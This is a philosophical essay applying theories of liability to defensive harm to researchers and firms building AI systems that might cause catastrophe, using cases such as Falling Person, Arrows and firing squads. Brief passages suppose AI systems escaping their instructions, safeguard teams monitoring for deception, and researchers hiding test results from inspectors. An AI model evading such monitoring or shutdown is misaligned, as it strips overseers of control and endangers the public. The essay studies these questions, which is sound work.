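Suppose an engineer is about to demolish a tower block. She has searched it twice and found no one, but a child is hiding in a cupboard. Like the Mistaken Resident, she has excellent evidence for a false belief and is about to kill someone innocent. On Quong's account, only the resident is liable, because the engineer has assumed nothing about the child's rights. It is hard to believe that this difference matters so much from the child's point of view.

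The careful researcher makes the same kind of mistake as the engineer. She knows there is a tiny risk, and she reasonably expects her project to be one of the 99,999 in which nothing goes wrong. If Clark is right, never having denied anyone's rights is not enough to protect her from liability.

Clark also objects that Quong excuses people who wrongly believe they have a lesser-evil justification. Suppose that the bystander in the trolley case has good evidence that five people are on the main track, but the figures there are shop mannequins. She is about to divert the trolley, which would kill the workman and save no one. She believes that the workman has a right to life but that five lives outweigh it, so Quong's account does not make her liable. A racer whose evidence supports racing makes the same mistake. She believes her project will prevent a worse disaster, but there is none to prevent.

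Quong could reply that it may still be permissible to stop these people. Saving a child easily justifies delaying a demolition, whether or not the engineer has lost any right, and the same applies to halting an AI project. This reply is good about permissibility but less convincing about compensation. If a passer-by cuts the detonator cable to save the child, few people would think he owes the engineer for the cable. One explanation is that she was liable to that small loss. Clark's objection may therefore be stronger for the modest harms a government might impose on a researcher than for killing.

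### Whether a project can borrow the benefits of a practice

Frowe objects instead that Quong should not justify one car trip by the benefits of driving in general. She points out that he counts only the risk of the particular trip, so a driver on an icy road can't excuse himself by saying that most trips are safe. Yet when Quong counts benefits, he includes everybody else's deliveries and bus rides.

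In one of her examples, an explosion at a power station has caused dangerous surges of electricity. A surgeon can save a patient only by turning on the theatre lights, which carries a 1 in 100 chance of giving someone moderate burns. The surgeon may turn them on, but her reasons don't justify a man at home turning on his hall light. The fact that both actions involve a switch is not a morally important similarity.

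Frowe concludes that if two people incidentally impose the same risk for equally valuable benefits, their actions are equally justified. A horse rider who has a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing control and killing a pedestrian is as justified as someone who imposes the same risk by driving to the cinema, although society depends much less on recreational riding than on cars. A man driving to murder his wife has no justification for endangering pedestrians, however carefully he drives.

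Frowe also considers the reply that checking why each person is driving would be too burdensome. She accepts that this may be a good reason not to check, but says it doesn't make the unjustified trips justified. Similarly, a government might reasonably decide not to examine the purpose of every AI project, and some of the projects it doesn't examine could still be wrong.

On Frowe's view, a researcher has to justify her own project by what it can be expected to achieve. If a rival would produce the same medicine six months later, she can count only six months of earlier treatment, and she cannot count cancers that other people's software will find. But the argument may be less damaging to AI researchers than to drivers. Frowe thinks a causal link between actions might be a reason to consider them together, and she finds no such link between one person's hall light and a surgeon's operation.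 AI projects often have such links, because many later programs can be built on a single general model. A researcher whose model makes useful medical tools possible can count some of their benefits, but she must then also count the dangers of whatever else people build with it.

### Whether anyone can bear the costs

Frowe's own proposal, the *internalisation model*, is that people may impose risks for their own benefit only if they are willing to bear at least the foreseeable harms. It separates two rights that Quong treats as inseparable. The pedestrian has no right that the careful driver stay at home, but she does have a right that he not make her bear the lethal harm his trip causes. He is therefore liable to defensive harm if his car is about to hit her, and he may not harm her to stop her defending herself.

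Frowe supports this with the example of an ordinary accident. Bobby's brakes fail through no fault of his own, and his car crashes into Alice's fence. Most people think he should pay for the damage, even if driving benefits everyone. Frowe argues that if he must pay afterwards, Alice may also damage his car to save the fence, provided the damage is proportionate.

Quong objects that shifting costs in this way is too unreliable to make risky activities permissible. Suppose that only 40% of accident victims receive compensation. If people may take risks only when the costs can be shifted back to them, it seems that the risks that harmed the other 60% should not have been taken. Defensive force is also unreliable, because many victims cannot defend themselves. Frowe answers that victims may use either method, so her model permits driving if enough potential victims can avoid the full costs by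 defending themselves or claiming compensation later.

No researcher could pay compensation for a global catastrophe. At $5 million for each death, a million deaths would cost $5 trillion. Frowe allows risk-takers to share their obligations through insurance, and the careful researcher's fair contribution would be $50 million, because her project has ten expected deaths. If 100,000 equally careful teams each paid that much, the fund would hold $5 trillion, enough for the one disaster they would cause on average. But there are far fewer than 100,000 such teams, and a disaster that killed a million people might also ruin the insurers. If everyone died, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation.

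So for the worst catastrophes, the only way to make researchers bear the losses from their gamble is to stop the project in time. A researcher willing to bear them would have to let inspectors see her work and accept a lawful halt, along with whatever she loses by it. If she hides test results so that nobody can stop her, she makes it impossible for others to avoid the harm her gamble may cause. Even complete openness might not be enough, because people can avoid that harm only if someone notices the danger in time. If that is unlikely, the project appears to be impermissible from the start on Frowe's model.

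Frowe's model concerns risks that people take for their own benefit, and she suggests that it may not cover paramedics and others whom the community has appointed to carry out its duties. The racer may say that she is protecting everyone, but nobody has appointed her. Frowe also takes no position on unforeseeable costs, so her model leaves open what the unwitting contributor owes.

### Otsuka's objection

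Otsuka doubts that Quong can consistently treat the resident and the driver differently. Quong says the driver threatens no right because nobody can reasonably demand that careful people stop driving. Otsuka replies that it is at least as unreasonable to demand that the resident do nothing when all his evidence indicates that a murderer is about to kill him. If rights depend on what people can reasonably demand, the visitor had no right against the resident's attack in those circumstances, so the resident threatens no right either and isn't liable.

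Quong's book contains an answer to this objection, which Otsuka had presented at a conference in 2018. Quong distinguishes which rights people have from whether a particular person has lost one. What it is reasonable to demand helps to answer the first question, but the second depends on what the right-holder has actually done, because people should be able to control whether they lose their rights. The visitor had a right against attack and did nothing to lose it, so the resident's evidence cannot take it away. Quong's 2023 reply to his critics addresses Christie, Lisa Hecht and Jonathan Parry, but not Otsuka or Frowe.

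Otsuka is not satisfied, arguing that what people care about is control over their lives, and that they lose some of it when they have fewer rights to begin with, as well as when their rights are easier to lose. Bolinger lends his objection some support by arguing that certain reasonable mistakes in self-defence do not violate the rights of the person who seemed to be attacking. Her explanation is that people are entitled to a fair distribution of the risk of unjust harm.

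Otsuka's objection is a serious problem for Quong's account of self-defence, but it makes little difference to whether the five researchers are liable. None of them thinks that the people she endangers have lost their rights. The careless researcher is liable because her evidence doesn't permit her project, and the gambler is liable because her medicines aren't important enough. Both verdicts would stand even if Quong had to accept that the Mistaken Resident is not liable.

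Burri (2025), in *Respect for Rights and Liability to Defensive Harm*, gives the agent's own situation even more weight. She argues that rights protect people against what is in fact harmful, but that the duties they impose concern only how others should deliberate and act given what they can know. Someone who fulfils those duties respects the rights, even if harm follows. Failing to fulfil them disrespects the rights, and this disrespect makes a person liable. How much harm she is liable to depends on what defenders reasonably think is necessary and proportionate in response.

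On this account, a careless researcher would be liable, but one who took every required step would not. The extent of the careless researcher's liability would depend partly on the inspector's evidence. Suppose the inspector reasonably believes that only closing the project will remove the danger, although a two-week delay would be enough. Burri's view seems to imply that the closure does not wrong the careless researcher. McMahan would say that it does, because he thinks nobody is liable to unnecessary harm.

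### Risk without consent

Quong's conditions for driving do not mention consent, and some people will think consent is what is missing in the case of AI. Suppose a surgeon operates on an unconscious patient without asking anyone, although he could easily have waited for her to wake up. Even if he has considered her interests carefully, the odds are in her favour and the operation succeeds, he has treated the decision as his to make, as though she had no right to refuse. A researcher who weighs the danger of AI against the medicines it could bring and then goes ahead seems to do the same to eight billion people. Drivers at least follow traffic laws that voters can change, and most of the people they endanger also use the roads. If a researcher works without any public rules about how much risk is acceptable, the only people who have approved the risk are those imposing it.

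The comparison with the surgeon has a weakness, however. The surgeon operates on the patient's body, whereas the researcher creates a risk as a side effect of doing something else. People constantly do this without asking. If everyone had a right to refuse every small risk, one person could prevent a city from building a hospital, because construction lorries are dangerous. Refusing also affects people who have not consented, since someone might die because others vetoed research that would have led to a cure.

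The careful researcher can add that she would have had little reason to test her system so thoroughly if she thought strangers had no right not to be killed by her. The racer whose evidence supports her decision can say that she expects every person on Earth to be safer because of what she is doing, which even the driver can't say.

These replies are convincing for small risks and for a racer whose estimates are sound, but they do little to defend the gambler. She has chosen to expose other people to a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe for benefits they may not want, and she could have asked a legislature or a regulator first. She can't get the consent of eight billion people, but that doesn't entitle her to decide alone. The careful researcher at the frontier is a harder case, because the risk she imposes is tiny for each person but significant in total.

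According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Clark argues that the most plausible understanding of the phrase "as if" best supports Thomson's causal account, not Quong's moral-status account. For Quong, whether a person treats others as if they lacked rights depends on what must be assumed, given her evidence, to justify her act. But the phrase could also refer to the act itself. Someone about to kill a person with a right to life is doing what would be permissible only if he had no such right, whatever her evidence and however much she respects him. On that interpretation, the demolition engineer treats the hidden child as if he lacked rights, and the careful researcher does the same to a million people. Under Thomson's account, neither woman's good evidence would protect her from liability.

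## The causal account and who counts as a threat

Thomson arrives at her account by dropping conditions one at a time. She starts with a villain who is attacking you: a man who has long hated you is trying to run you down in a truck. You may blow up the truck to save your life. Suppose instead that someone had injected the driver with a drug that made him temporarily insane. Thomson thinks you may still blow up the truck, so the first driver's villainy can't be what made it permissible. Next she considers a picnicker whom a villain pushes off a cliff towards a sunbather. The picnicker isn't attacking anyone, but she thinks the sunbather may still deflect him.

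Each of the three men will kill you unless you kill him first. Thomson argues that even this does not explain why killing them is permissible. If it did, the first driver could shoot you as soon as you took aim, since you would then be about to kill him. She concludes that the explanation must also include your right not to be killed.

### From the victim's right to Falling Person

Here is Thomson's argument applied to Falling Person, whom the wind blows down a well onto a trapped man:

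1. The trapped man has a right that she not kill him.
2. If she lands on him and kills him, she will violate that right.
3. Unless he kills her, she will land on him and kill him.
4. So, in the circumstances, she has no right that he not kill her.

The second step is the most controversial, because the person who poses the threat isn't doing anything. Thomson defends it by returning to the drugged driver. He has no right to run you over, and she takes this to mean that you have a right that he not do so. If he kills you, he will be fully excused, but an excuse is not a permission, so he will have violated your right without being at fault. Thomson thinks violating a right doesn't require agency either. A person can kill without acting, just as a piano can. If a piano falls off a roof onto Alfred and he dies, it is correct to say that the piano killed him.

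She also cites the philosopher Frances Kamm's observation that if the picnicker could steer himself away from the sunbather as he fell, he would have to, even if it took a greater sacrifice than a passer-by would have to make to save her. This is easy to explain if landing on her would violate her right.

Some people think that killing the picnicker is only excusable. Thomson suspects that they also think he would violate no right by landing on the sunbather. If so, they agree with her that defensive killing is permissible when it prevents a rights violation, and disagree only about whether the picnicker is about to commit one.

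The four steps do not depend on what a person believes, how carefully she has checked, or what her evidence supports. If a researcher's project will kill a million people in violation of their rights, she has no right against being stopped, however good her test results were. But the third step requires that she *will* kill them. Thomson leaves open cases where the harm is uncertain, so her argument is little help to an inspector who knows only that a project has a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe.

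### Stones and blocked exits

McMahan, Otsuka and others object that Thomson's reasoning would also apply to stones. A stone has no right to kill anyone. If lacking that right is enough to give Falling Person a duty not to kill, then a falling stone has the same duty and violates someone's right when it lands on him.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes a reply from Kamm. If only moral agents have rights, anyone who thinks that Falling Person has a right to life must think she is a moral agent. A stone is not a moral agent, so Thomson can restrict her claim to moral agents. A person can also fail in a duty without exercising agency. A friend who promises to meet you for lunch and forgets has broken his promise, even though he didn't choose to forget.

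This reply deals with the stone but is less convincing about Falling Person. The friend could have written the appointment down, while Falling Person could do nothing at any stage. McMahan (2018) argues in *Nonresponsible Killers* that nobody can have a duty not to be hurled at someone else, because people can have duties only to do what they can do.

The case against researchers doesn't depend on Thomson's claim that Falling Person violates a right. A researcher chooses to build her system and could have chosen other work. To show that a careful researcher is liable, Thomson needs to be right only about the drugged driver, who violates a right without being at fault. Someone could accept that and still deny that Falling Person violates any right.

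Another objection concerns people who block your escape. In another of Thomson's cases, a villain is shooting at you, and your only escape is across a bridge that will hold one person. A man is already on it. Thomson says that you may not rush onto the bridge and topple him into the valley. But if he were blocking the bridge so that you would die, he would surely be liable to defensive harm. He plays the same causal role in both versions, so if neither fault nor agency matters, he must be liable when he is innocent too.

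Thomson could say that the man on the bridge won't kill you, because the gunman will. That protects the innocent man, but it also protects the malicious one unless his malice makes a difference. She could hardly say it does, because she argued that fault is irrelevant when weighing one life against another.

An AI project could easily involve innocent people of this kind. A technician might change the locks on a server room as part of a routine upgrade and, without knowing it, keep out inspectors who need to shut down a system that is about to cause a catastrophe. If causal role is all that matters, she is as liable as a manager who changed the locks to keep the inspectors out.

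### Frowe's direct threats, indirect threats and bystanders

Thomson and Frowe both allow the trapped man to kill Falling Person, and both pay close attention to what people cause, but they disagree about what makes someone liable. Thomson thinks that being about to violate someone's right by killing them is sufficient to lose one's own. Frowe, in *Defensive Killing* (2014), sides with McMahan and holds that only people who are morally responsible for a threat are liable. Christie uses the label "causal accounts" widely, for any theory on which a causal contribution to a threat is necessary for liability, and so includes McMahan, Otsuka and Ferzan.

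Frowe divides people into three groups by their causal role, and then considers what may be done to the innocent members of each:

- A *direct threat* is going to kill the victim unless someone stops her. Falling Person is an example. She isn't liable, but the victim or a third party may kill her anyway.
- An *indirect threat* endangers the victim but isn't going to kill him. The man on the bridge is an example. If he is innocent, he isn't liable, and the victim may not kill him to save one life.
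- A *bystander* does not endanger the victim at all. She cannot be liable, and others may harm her only as the lesser evil.

Anyone in the first two groups can be liable if she is responsible for the threat. Barry (2018), in *Material Contribution, Responsibility, and Liability*, explains that on Frowe's view a person lacks responsibility for a threat in two cases. Either she exercises no agency at all, or she reasonably believes that avoiding the threat would place a greater burden on her than she is required to bear. For example, if I could avoid bruising your finger only by losing a leg, I am not responsible for the threat to your finger.

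Frowe bases the permission to kill innocent direct threats on duties. She thinks we must make greater sacrifices to avoid killing people than to avoid endangering them indirectly, and that others may enforce this duty. Falling Person need not give up her life to avoid crushing the man below, but she must accept serious harm. If that harm is paralysis, killing her adds the difference between paralysis and death. Frowe thinks the man may impose this extra harm as the lesser evil because it is small compared with the loss of his whole life.

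McMahan finds little difference between being liable to a harm and lacking a right against it because one has a duty to bear it. Frowe's innocent direct threats are liable to some harm in Tadros's broad sense of liability. McMahan's main objection is that Falling Person has no such duty. She need not bear more harm than an uninvolved stranger would have to bear to save the same man.

He tests this with a case in which a villain is about to drop McMahan's unconscious body on someone, causing an injury almost as bad as death. If McMahan makes a substantial sacrifice, the villain will instead drop a stranger's body on a different person, who will die. McMahan is slightly inclined to make the sacrifice, but he thinks this comes from squeamishness about being involved and that he ought not to make it.

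Frowe's argument would be hard to extend to researchers even if McMahan were wrong. Frowe argues that Falling Person must bear so much partly because a person is her body, and so has a special responsibility for what it does. A researcher is not her AI system, so if she is in no way responsible for the danger, her position is closer to that of the man on the bridge than to Falling Person's.

Frowe also compares shooting Falling Person with stepping out of her way, which would also lead to her death. Frowe thinks stepping aside is obviously permissible and finds no morally important difference between the two. McMahan replies that a man who steps aside is only refusing to be the cushion that would save her. Similarly, a government that stops lending its computers to an AI project withdraws help, whereas one that seizes the project's own computers does harm. If McMahan is right, the government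 needs a stronger justification for seizing the computers than for ending the loan.

### Bystanders who could have helped

Barry accepts Frowe's three groups but denies that bystanders are never liable. In his example, a heavy cart is rolling downhill towards Vicky. Abel had nothing to do with setting it in motion, but he is standing beside a button that he knows will raise a fence and protect her. He doesn't bother to press it.

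Frowe discusses a similar case, in which a walker ignores a drowning child. She says the walker is to blame for breaking a duty to rescue but isn't responsible for the threat, because the walker didn't contribute to it. Barry thinks that Abel isn't responsible for the start of the threat but becomes responsible for its persistence. If Vicky can now save herself only by injuring him, he has no complaint, and he may be liable to more than the trivial burden of pressing the button, because his refusal to press it means someone has to suffer a larger loss.

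He adds a comparison that is hard for Frowe to answer. Suppose the wind blows Dirk into the cart and sets it rolling. Frowe would let Vicky kill Dirk as a side effect of saving herself, although Dirk has done nothing wrong. It would be odd if Vicky had to spare Abel, who could easily have saved her and chose not to.

Barry's argument leaves people at the edges of an AI project more exposed to liability than Frowe's does. Suppose an engineer at another company knows of a fault that will make a rival's system lethal, and could report it in one email. If she deletes the draft because she wants to see the rival embarrassed, she resembles Abel. But Barry limits his claim to people who very culpably fail to prevent serious harm, and he notes that bystanders rarely understand a situation as clearly as Abel does. An engineer who has heard only a vague rumour, or who could lose her career by reporting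 the fault, is much less exposed.

### Why researchers are usually indirect threats

In Frowe's sense, Dirk would be a direct threat if he pushed the cart at Vicky, because nobody else's choices come between the push and her death. An AI researcher is rarely in this position, because one team collects the data, another trains the model, executives decide to release it, and customers give it tasks. The researcher endangers people, but someone or something else will do the killing.

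Rodin and the legal scholar Adil Haque have defended views on which only direct threats are liable to be killed, not those who help them. On a view like this, the researcher might not be liable, or at least not to much harm. The standard counterexample, adapted from Frowe, is **Arrows**. Annabel makes arrows and hands them to Annika, who dips them in poison and hands them to Andy, who is shooting at a victim. The victim can't reach Andy, and can save herself only by shooting one of the two women. It seems that she may, since they are morally no better than he is.

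Defenders of the restriction usually reply that liability does pass back when people work together to pose a threat. This helps with Arrows, but it is unclear what it implies about a laboratory. Its employees work together, and what they build is dangerous, but unlike the three archers, they have no shared plan to hurt anyone. Arrows therefore shows that indirect threats can be liable, but not that sincere ones are.

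A more moderate view sets stricter conditions for the liability of indirect threats. Its supporters appeal to pairs of cases like this one, based on Draper's work. In the first case, a man will kill you unless you shoot an innocent person. In the second, he will kill you unless you tell him the code to a safe, where he keeps the gun he will then use to kill that person. Many people think it is wrong to shoot, but are more willing to excuse or even permit telling him the code. If enabling a killing is easier to justify than committing one, a researcher might have a good enough reason to contribute to a dangerous system that others will release, even though the same reason would not justify releasing it herself.

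Frowe denies that a person's place in the causal chain matters in itself. She imagines ten people who feed a house fire, knowing the owner is trapped inside. If they stand in a line and pass logs forward, only the person nearest the flames throws any on the fire, but if they stand in a circle, they all do. It is hard to believe that nine of them could reduce their liability by forming a line. She thinks distance seems to matter because people further back usually know less about where their contribution will end up, and because there is more time to stop the threat less harmfully.

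That explanation fits AI research well. A programmer who improves a general training method may have little idea what others will do with it. A colleague who tunes a particular model just before its release knows much more about how it will be used. If she is more liable, her knowledge explains why better than her closeness to the release does.

### Whether an AI system's own action breaks the chain

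English and American criminal law generally treats the free and deliberate act of another adult as breaking the causal chain between an earlier act and a death. If I tell you who murdered your brother and you decide to kill the murderer, the law doesn't usually count me as his killer, even if I hoped you would do it. An act by someone who doesn't understand what he is doing doesn't break the chain. In an English case of 1840, a mother gave her baby's nurse poison and said it was medicine. The nurse left the bottle on a mantelpiece, and a five-year-old boy gave some of it to the baby, who died. The judges upheld the mother's conviction for murder.

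When an AI system does something its makers never intended, whether it breaks the causal chain as an adult does depends on what kind of thing it is. If it is a complex machine, it doesn't break the chain, just as a runaway cart doesn't, and a researcher who starts it by herself may even be a direct threat. If it makes choices but isn't responsible for them, it resembles the boy with the bottle. Only a morally responsible system would be comparable to the avenging brother, and there is no agreement that any existing system is morally responsible.

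Even then, the researcher would not automatically escape liability, since Andy's free choice to shoot doesn't protect Annabel from liability. The researcher would also have helped to shape the system's aims, which is more like raising an assassin than arming one. The system's unpredictability is a better defence than its independence, but it protects her only if she had no reason to expect that the system might behave dangerously. A researcher who has read that similar systems escape their instructions has such a reason.

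Later human decisions may also affect who should bear the loss first. In *Accountability and Intervening Agency* (2016), Saba Bazargan (now Bazargan-Forward) argues that a person who uses someone else's contribution to do wrong also wrongs the contributor, by making her accountable for the result. Suppose a researcher's managers promise to run six months of tests but release her system after a week. If a catastrophe follows, they have wronged her as well as the victims. She may still be liable to some loss, but she seems to have a good claim that they should bear it before she does.

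### Five laboratories and one lethal system

Christie's firing squad case tests whether people who contribute nothing to a threat can be liable. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, five riflemen are about to execute a prisoner unjustly, but only one of their rifles is loaded. The prisoner has a hidden gun, and shooting any one of the riflemen will scare off the rest.

Suppose that five laboratories are building systems on equally good evidence, and that only the fourth's will prove lethal. They have agreed that if a government halts one of them, all five will stop. Halting the fourth laboratory would cost its staff $500 million, and halting any of the others would cost $50 million.

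Under a strict causal requirement, only the fourth laboratory's staff can be liable. If the government knew which system was lethal, it would apparently have to impose the $500 million loss, although a $50 million loss would prevent the catastrophe equally well. If the government could not reach the fourth laboratory, it could still halt one of the others as the lesser evil, but it would wrong the staff there unless it compensated them. In reality, if the government halted all five in time, only one of the five groups would have lost a right, and no court could tell which.

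McMahan and Otsuka could repeat their comparison with gambling, but Christie points out that it could equally support the opposite conclusion. Each rifleman knowingly joined a squad that might kill an innocent man, so one could just as well say that he gambled on not becoming the prisoner's only available target.

Tadros has a better argument for treating the riflemen differently, based on a case in which two women each write to a hit man, asking him to kill Dan. One letter gets lost, and the hit man acts on the other. If Dan can save himself only by using one of the women as a shield, Tadros thinks he should use the one whose letter arrived. If she does nothing, she will have killed him, whereas the other will only have failed to save him. Christie replies that the woman whose letter was lost has also *tried* to kill him, which an ordinary passer-by has not. He also suggests changing the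 case so that neither woman knows the attack is coming. Then neither is failing to save Dan in any sense that counts against her, and the difference Tadros relies on disappears.

Both examples involve people doing something plainly wrong, so they are a poor guide to sincere researchers. The case against the causal requirement is strong only when the people it protects are to blame. If the five laboratories are staffed by gamblers who know that they are imposing a 1 in 100 risk without justification, it seems arbitrary that the staff of one should lose their rights and the staff of the other four should not. But if they are staffed by careful researchers doing harmless and useful work, apart from the one project that goes wrong, they are like five conscientious drivers, one of whom has a car that is out of control. Few people would think that the pedestrian may blow up one of the other four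 cars, even if that would somehow save her.

### Thomson and Frowe on the five researchers

Thomson's argument is about people who will themselves kill, and she does not say whether it extends to those who contribute to a killing by others. On a narrow reading, only a killer violates the victim's right, so most AI researchers would not be liable, because other people will release and run their systems. On a wide reading, people also have a right that others not contribute to their deaths. This would make researchers liable, but it makes it harder to explain why the man on the bridge is protected. Thomson allows that someone whose causal involvement is minimal might count as a bystander.

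| Researcher | Thomson, narrow reading | Thomson, wide reading | Frowe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Liable only if she counts as the killer | Liable | Probably liable |
| Careless | Liable only if she counts as the killer | Liable | Liable |
| Gambler | Liable only if she counts as the killer | Liable unless the benefits really justify the deaths | Liable unless the benefits justify the risk |
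| Racer | Liable only if she counts as the killer | Liable | Depends on whether she could reasonably have stopped |
| Unwitting contributor | Not liable | Liable unless her part was minimal | Not liable |

Thomson's view treats the careful researcher and the careless one alike, because what they knew or should have known makes no difference to whether their systems will kill people. Frowe's view also treats them alike, but because each could have foreseen some danger and avoided it by making a bearable sacrifice, such as running more tests or taking another job. The careful researcher's case is less certain, because the risk she took was so small and because Frowe requires less of indirect threats than of direct ones. But in her later work on risk, Frowe holds careful drivers liable for the accidents they cause, which suggests she would hold the careful researcher liable too.

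The racer is a harder case. On the wide reading of Thomson's account, she is liable even if her fears about her rivals are reasonable. On Frowe's view, a person isn't responsible for a threat if she reasonably believes that avoiding it would place a greater burden on her than she is required to bear. If the racer's evidence supports the earlier estimate of an 18% risk from her rivals, stopping would increase the danger to herself and everyone she cares about, so she might be an innocent indirect threat. If her evidence supports the 8% estimate, she doesn't have this excuse.

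The two views differ most over an unwitting contributor whose part is large. Suppose a safety check would have shut down the dangerous system, but the check fails only because of a rounding error in her mathematical library. She is liable on the wide reading of Thomson's account because her contribution is far from minimal, but she isn't liable on Frowe's account because she had no reason to think the error could hurt anyone.

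She could lose that protection under Barry's argument about persistence. If a user clearly explains to her the error and what it is about to cause, and she leaves the message unanswered when she could correct the error in ten minutes, she becomes responsible for a threat that she started innocently. She would then have little ground for complaint if the authorities took control of the library and corrected it without her consent.

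## Firms whose employees all act in good faith

Each dangerous project considered so far has had one researcher. A system that could kill a million people would more likely come from a firm with hundreds of people, and a firm can take a risk that none of its employees has accepted.

Suppose a firm has ten teams, each in charge of one safeguard. One filters what the AI system produces, another restricts its internet access, another watches it for signs of deception, and so on. Each team tests its safeguard honestly and finds a 1% chance that it will fail. The teams all believe that a catastrophe could happen only if all ten safeguards failed. If the failures are independent, the chance of that is 0.01¹⁰, or one in 100 billion billion, so a 1% failure rate for each safeguard seems cautious.

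In fact, the parts fit together so that the failure of any one safeguard is enough to cause disaster. The chance that all ten hold is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90.4%, so the firm is running a 9.6% risk. With a million lives at stake, the expected toll is about 96,000 deaths. The racer accepted almost the same risk, but unlike the firm's employees, she knew about it.

A firm might have ten teams, each with a 1% risk that its safeguard fails, where any one failure is enough to cause harm. The firm's total risk is 1% if the safeguards always fail together, as they would if a single flaw defeated them all, and 10% if no two ever fail together. To be sure of keeping the total to 1%, the firm would have to hold each team to 0.1%, and no team could work out that limit from its own test results.

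Somebody should have added up the teams' estimates, but suppose that nobody had that job. The team leaders reasonably thought that the safety office was doing it. The safety office reasonably thought that its task was to check each team's tests, because the founders, who have since retired, had set it up to do that.

### A decision that nobody supports

Voting can also lead a firm to do something that every voter thinks is wrong. *Group Responsibility* (List 2019) describes how this can happen in a court with three judges, and it can also happen in a committee that decides whether to release an AI system. Suppose the firm's policy is to release a system if its tests were adequate, its containment is reliable and its benefits are worth the remaining risk.

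| Committee member | Tests adequate? | Containment reliable? | Benefits worth the risk? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

All three members oppose the release, but for different reasons. If the committee votes on each condition and then applies the policy to the results, the firm will release the system.

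The committee could avoid this by voting directly on the release, but then the firm would hold back a system that, according to its own minutes, meets all its conditions. Stephanie Collins, in *Who Does Wrong When an Organisation Does Wrong?*, discusses a tenure committee that does something similar. On each of teaching, research and service to the university, a majority finds Mr Borderline good enough. The committee still denies him tenure, because each member thinks he falls short on one of the three. Collins supposes that the members voted in good faith on reasonable evidence and could not change the rules. She concludes that the committee wronged him although none of its members did.

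More generally, List reports that a group deciding democratically can't always follow the majority on every one of several connected questions if it wants its views to be consistent.

When the decision is about danger, voting on each condition separately also loses information. Suppose a two-to-one vote means a condition is two-thirds likely to hold, and the three conditions are independent. If each condition passes two to one, the chance that all three hold is 8/27, or about 30%. The committee has then accepted all three, although at least one is probably false.

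### The case for treating a firm as an agent

If a firm's risks and decisions can differ this much from those of its employees, perhaps the firm is an agent too. Peter French defended this view in the 1980s. According to Collins's summary in *Organizations as Wrongdoers*, French's criteria are that a group has procedures for choosing what to do, enforceable codes of conduct, and replaceable members whose roles give them power over others. Because members can be replaced, a firm can keep following a policy after everyone who adopted it has left.

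Christian List and Philip Pettit developed the idea in *Group Agency* (2011). In his later chapter, List defines an intentional agent as something that represents how things are, has goals, and acts on its surroundings to achieve those goals. Even a thermostat just about qualifies. To be morally responsible, an agent must meet three more conditions:

1. It can make judgments about what is right and wrong, and those judgments can guide what it does.
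2. It has the information it needs to judge its choices, or reasonable access to that information.
3. It has the freedom and control needed to make those choices.

A firm can meet the first condition if, for example, its release committee must ask whether a risk is acceptable and can stop a release when the answer is no. The third condition requires the firm's actions to come from its own decisions. If an employee secretly releases a system against company policy, the release is more like a muscle spasm than an action of the firm.

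Pettit argues in *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation* that corporations, like all conversable agents, are fit to be held responsible for their actions. A conversable agent is, roughly, one that others can reason with and hold to what it says.

AI companies now publish documents, such as Anthropic's risk report, that show how a firm forms and records a judgment about risk. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, an internal advisory group reviews the evidence about a model's dangers and makes recommendations, and the company's leaders decide. A judgment made this way belongs to the company, even if few of its employees would have put it in the same words. But a company that published such a document and ignored it would not meet List's first condition.

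List's main argument for the existence of group agents is that the social sciences can't do without them. Economists explain what firms do by the firms' goals and beliefs, and if our best explanations need something, we have some reason to think it is real. Collins adds the example of a civil servant who campaigns at weekends against a new coalmine but processes its permit on Monday. To explain why she processes it, we have to mention the state's decision as well as her own views. These arguments are fairly good evidence that firms have goals, but weaker evidence that firms can respond to moral reasons, since the firms in economic models pursue only profit.

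Another reason for believing in group agents is that we sometimes seem to need someone to blame. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank after leaving Zeebrugge, and almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found terrible safety standards throughout the company, but the law held no individual responsible to a degree that matched the disaster. List warns that such a gap in responsibility proves nothing by itself. If an unforeseeable movement of pedestrians causes a fatal crush in a town centre, and nobody has behaved badly, perhaps nobody is responsible.

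### The view that only people are agents

In *From Individual to Collective Responsibility*, Ludwig (2019) denies that there are group agents. On this view, a group does something when its members each contribute to bringing it about. "The Supreme Court ruled" means that each justice contributed to the ruling by voting. If a group is responsible for a harm, all the responsibility belongs to its members. Ludwig argues that otherwise we could blame a group without giving anyone a moral reason to behave differently.

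Ludwig thinks each employee's share of the blame wouldn't be small. If ten men beat someone to death, each is as responsible as he would be had he done it alone. Otherwise they could reduce their guilt by inviting more people to join in. Ludwig extends this to harms that nobody intends. Suppose ten men are filling an aquarium tank with buckets when they notice that a toddler has fallen in, and they keep pouring because they will get a bonus for finishing by noon. Each is fully responsible for the child's death, and Ludwig holds that the same is true of people who *should have* foreseen such a death.

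Whether members of the ten safeguard teams are responsible therefore depends on whether they should have foreseen that one failure was enough to cause harm. If so, each member is as responsible as if she had imposed the whole 9.6% risk alone. If not, no one is responsible, and the firm cannot be blamed instead.

What an employee should have foreseen depends largely on her role and on what she could leave to colleagues. Ludwig acknowledges that roles, hierarchies and delegation are important but sets them aside for lack of space. These are the main features that distinguish a firm from a gang, and the argument is least developed on them.

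Collins's chapter on the tenure committee suggests an answer to the worry that blaming a group gives its members no reason to change. She argues that when an organisation does wrong, its members have a duty to disavow the wrong if their roles allow it. An employee who learns of the 9.6% figure could record an objection at the next safety review. Private regret would not be enough, because only what she does as part of her role counts as the organisation's disavowal. If she says nothing, she does a wrong of her own, though the original wrong wasn't hers. She may have an excuse if speaking up would demand too much of her or if the problem was very hard to discover.

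Ludwig could accept this duty and explain it without appealing to a group agent. Anyone who discovers that she is helping to endanger a million people has a strong reason to speak up, whoever is to blame.

### The four accounts applied to the firm

If the firm is an agent, the responsibility account gives the clearest verdict. The firm chose work that requires precautions, and the danger comes from its failure to check how the safeguards combine. It could have foreseen the risk from the estimates in its own files, so it is liable. It also seems more responsible than any employee. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McMahan thinks that when several people are responsible for a threat and the harm can't be divided among them, the most responsible person should bear all of it, even if the difference in responsibility is slight. If that applies to firms too, the firm should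 lose its assets before an employee loses her pay.

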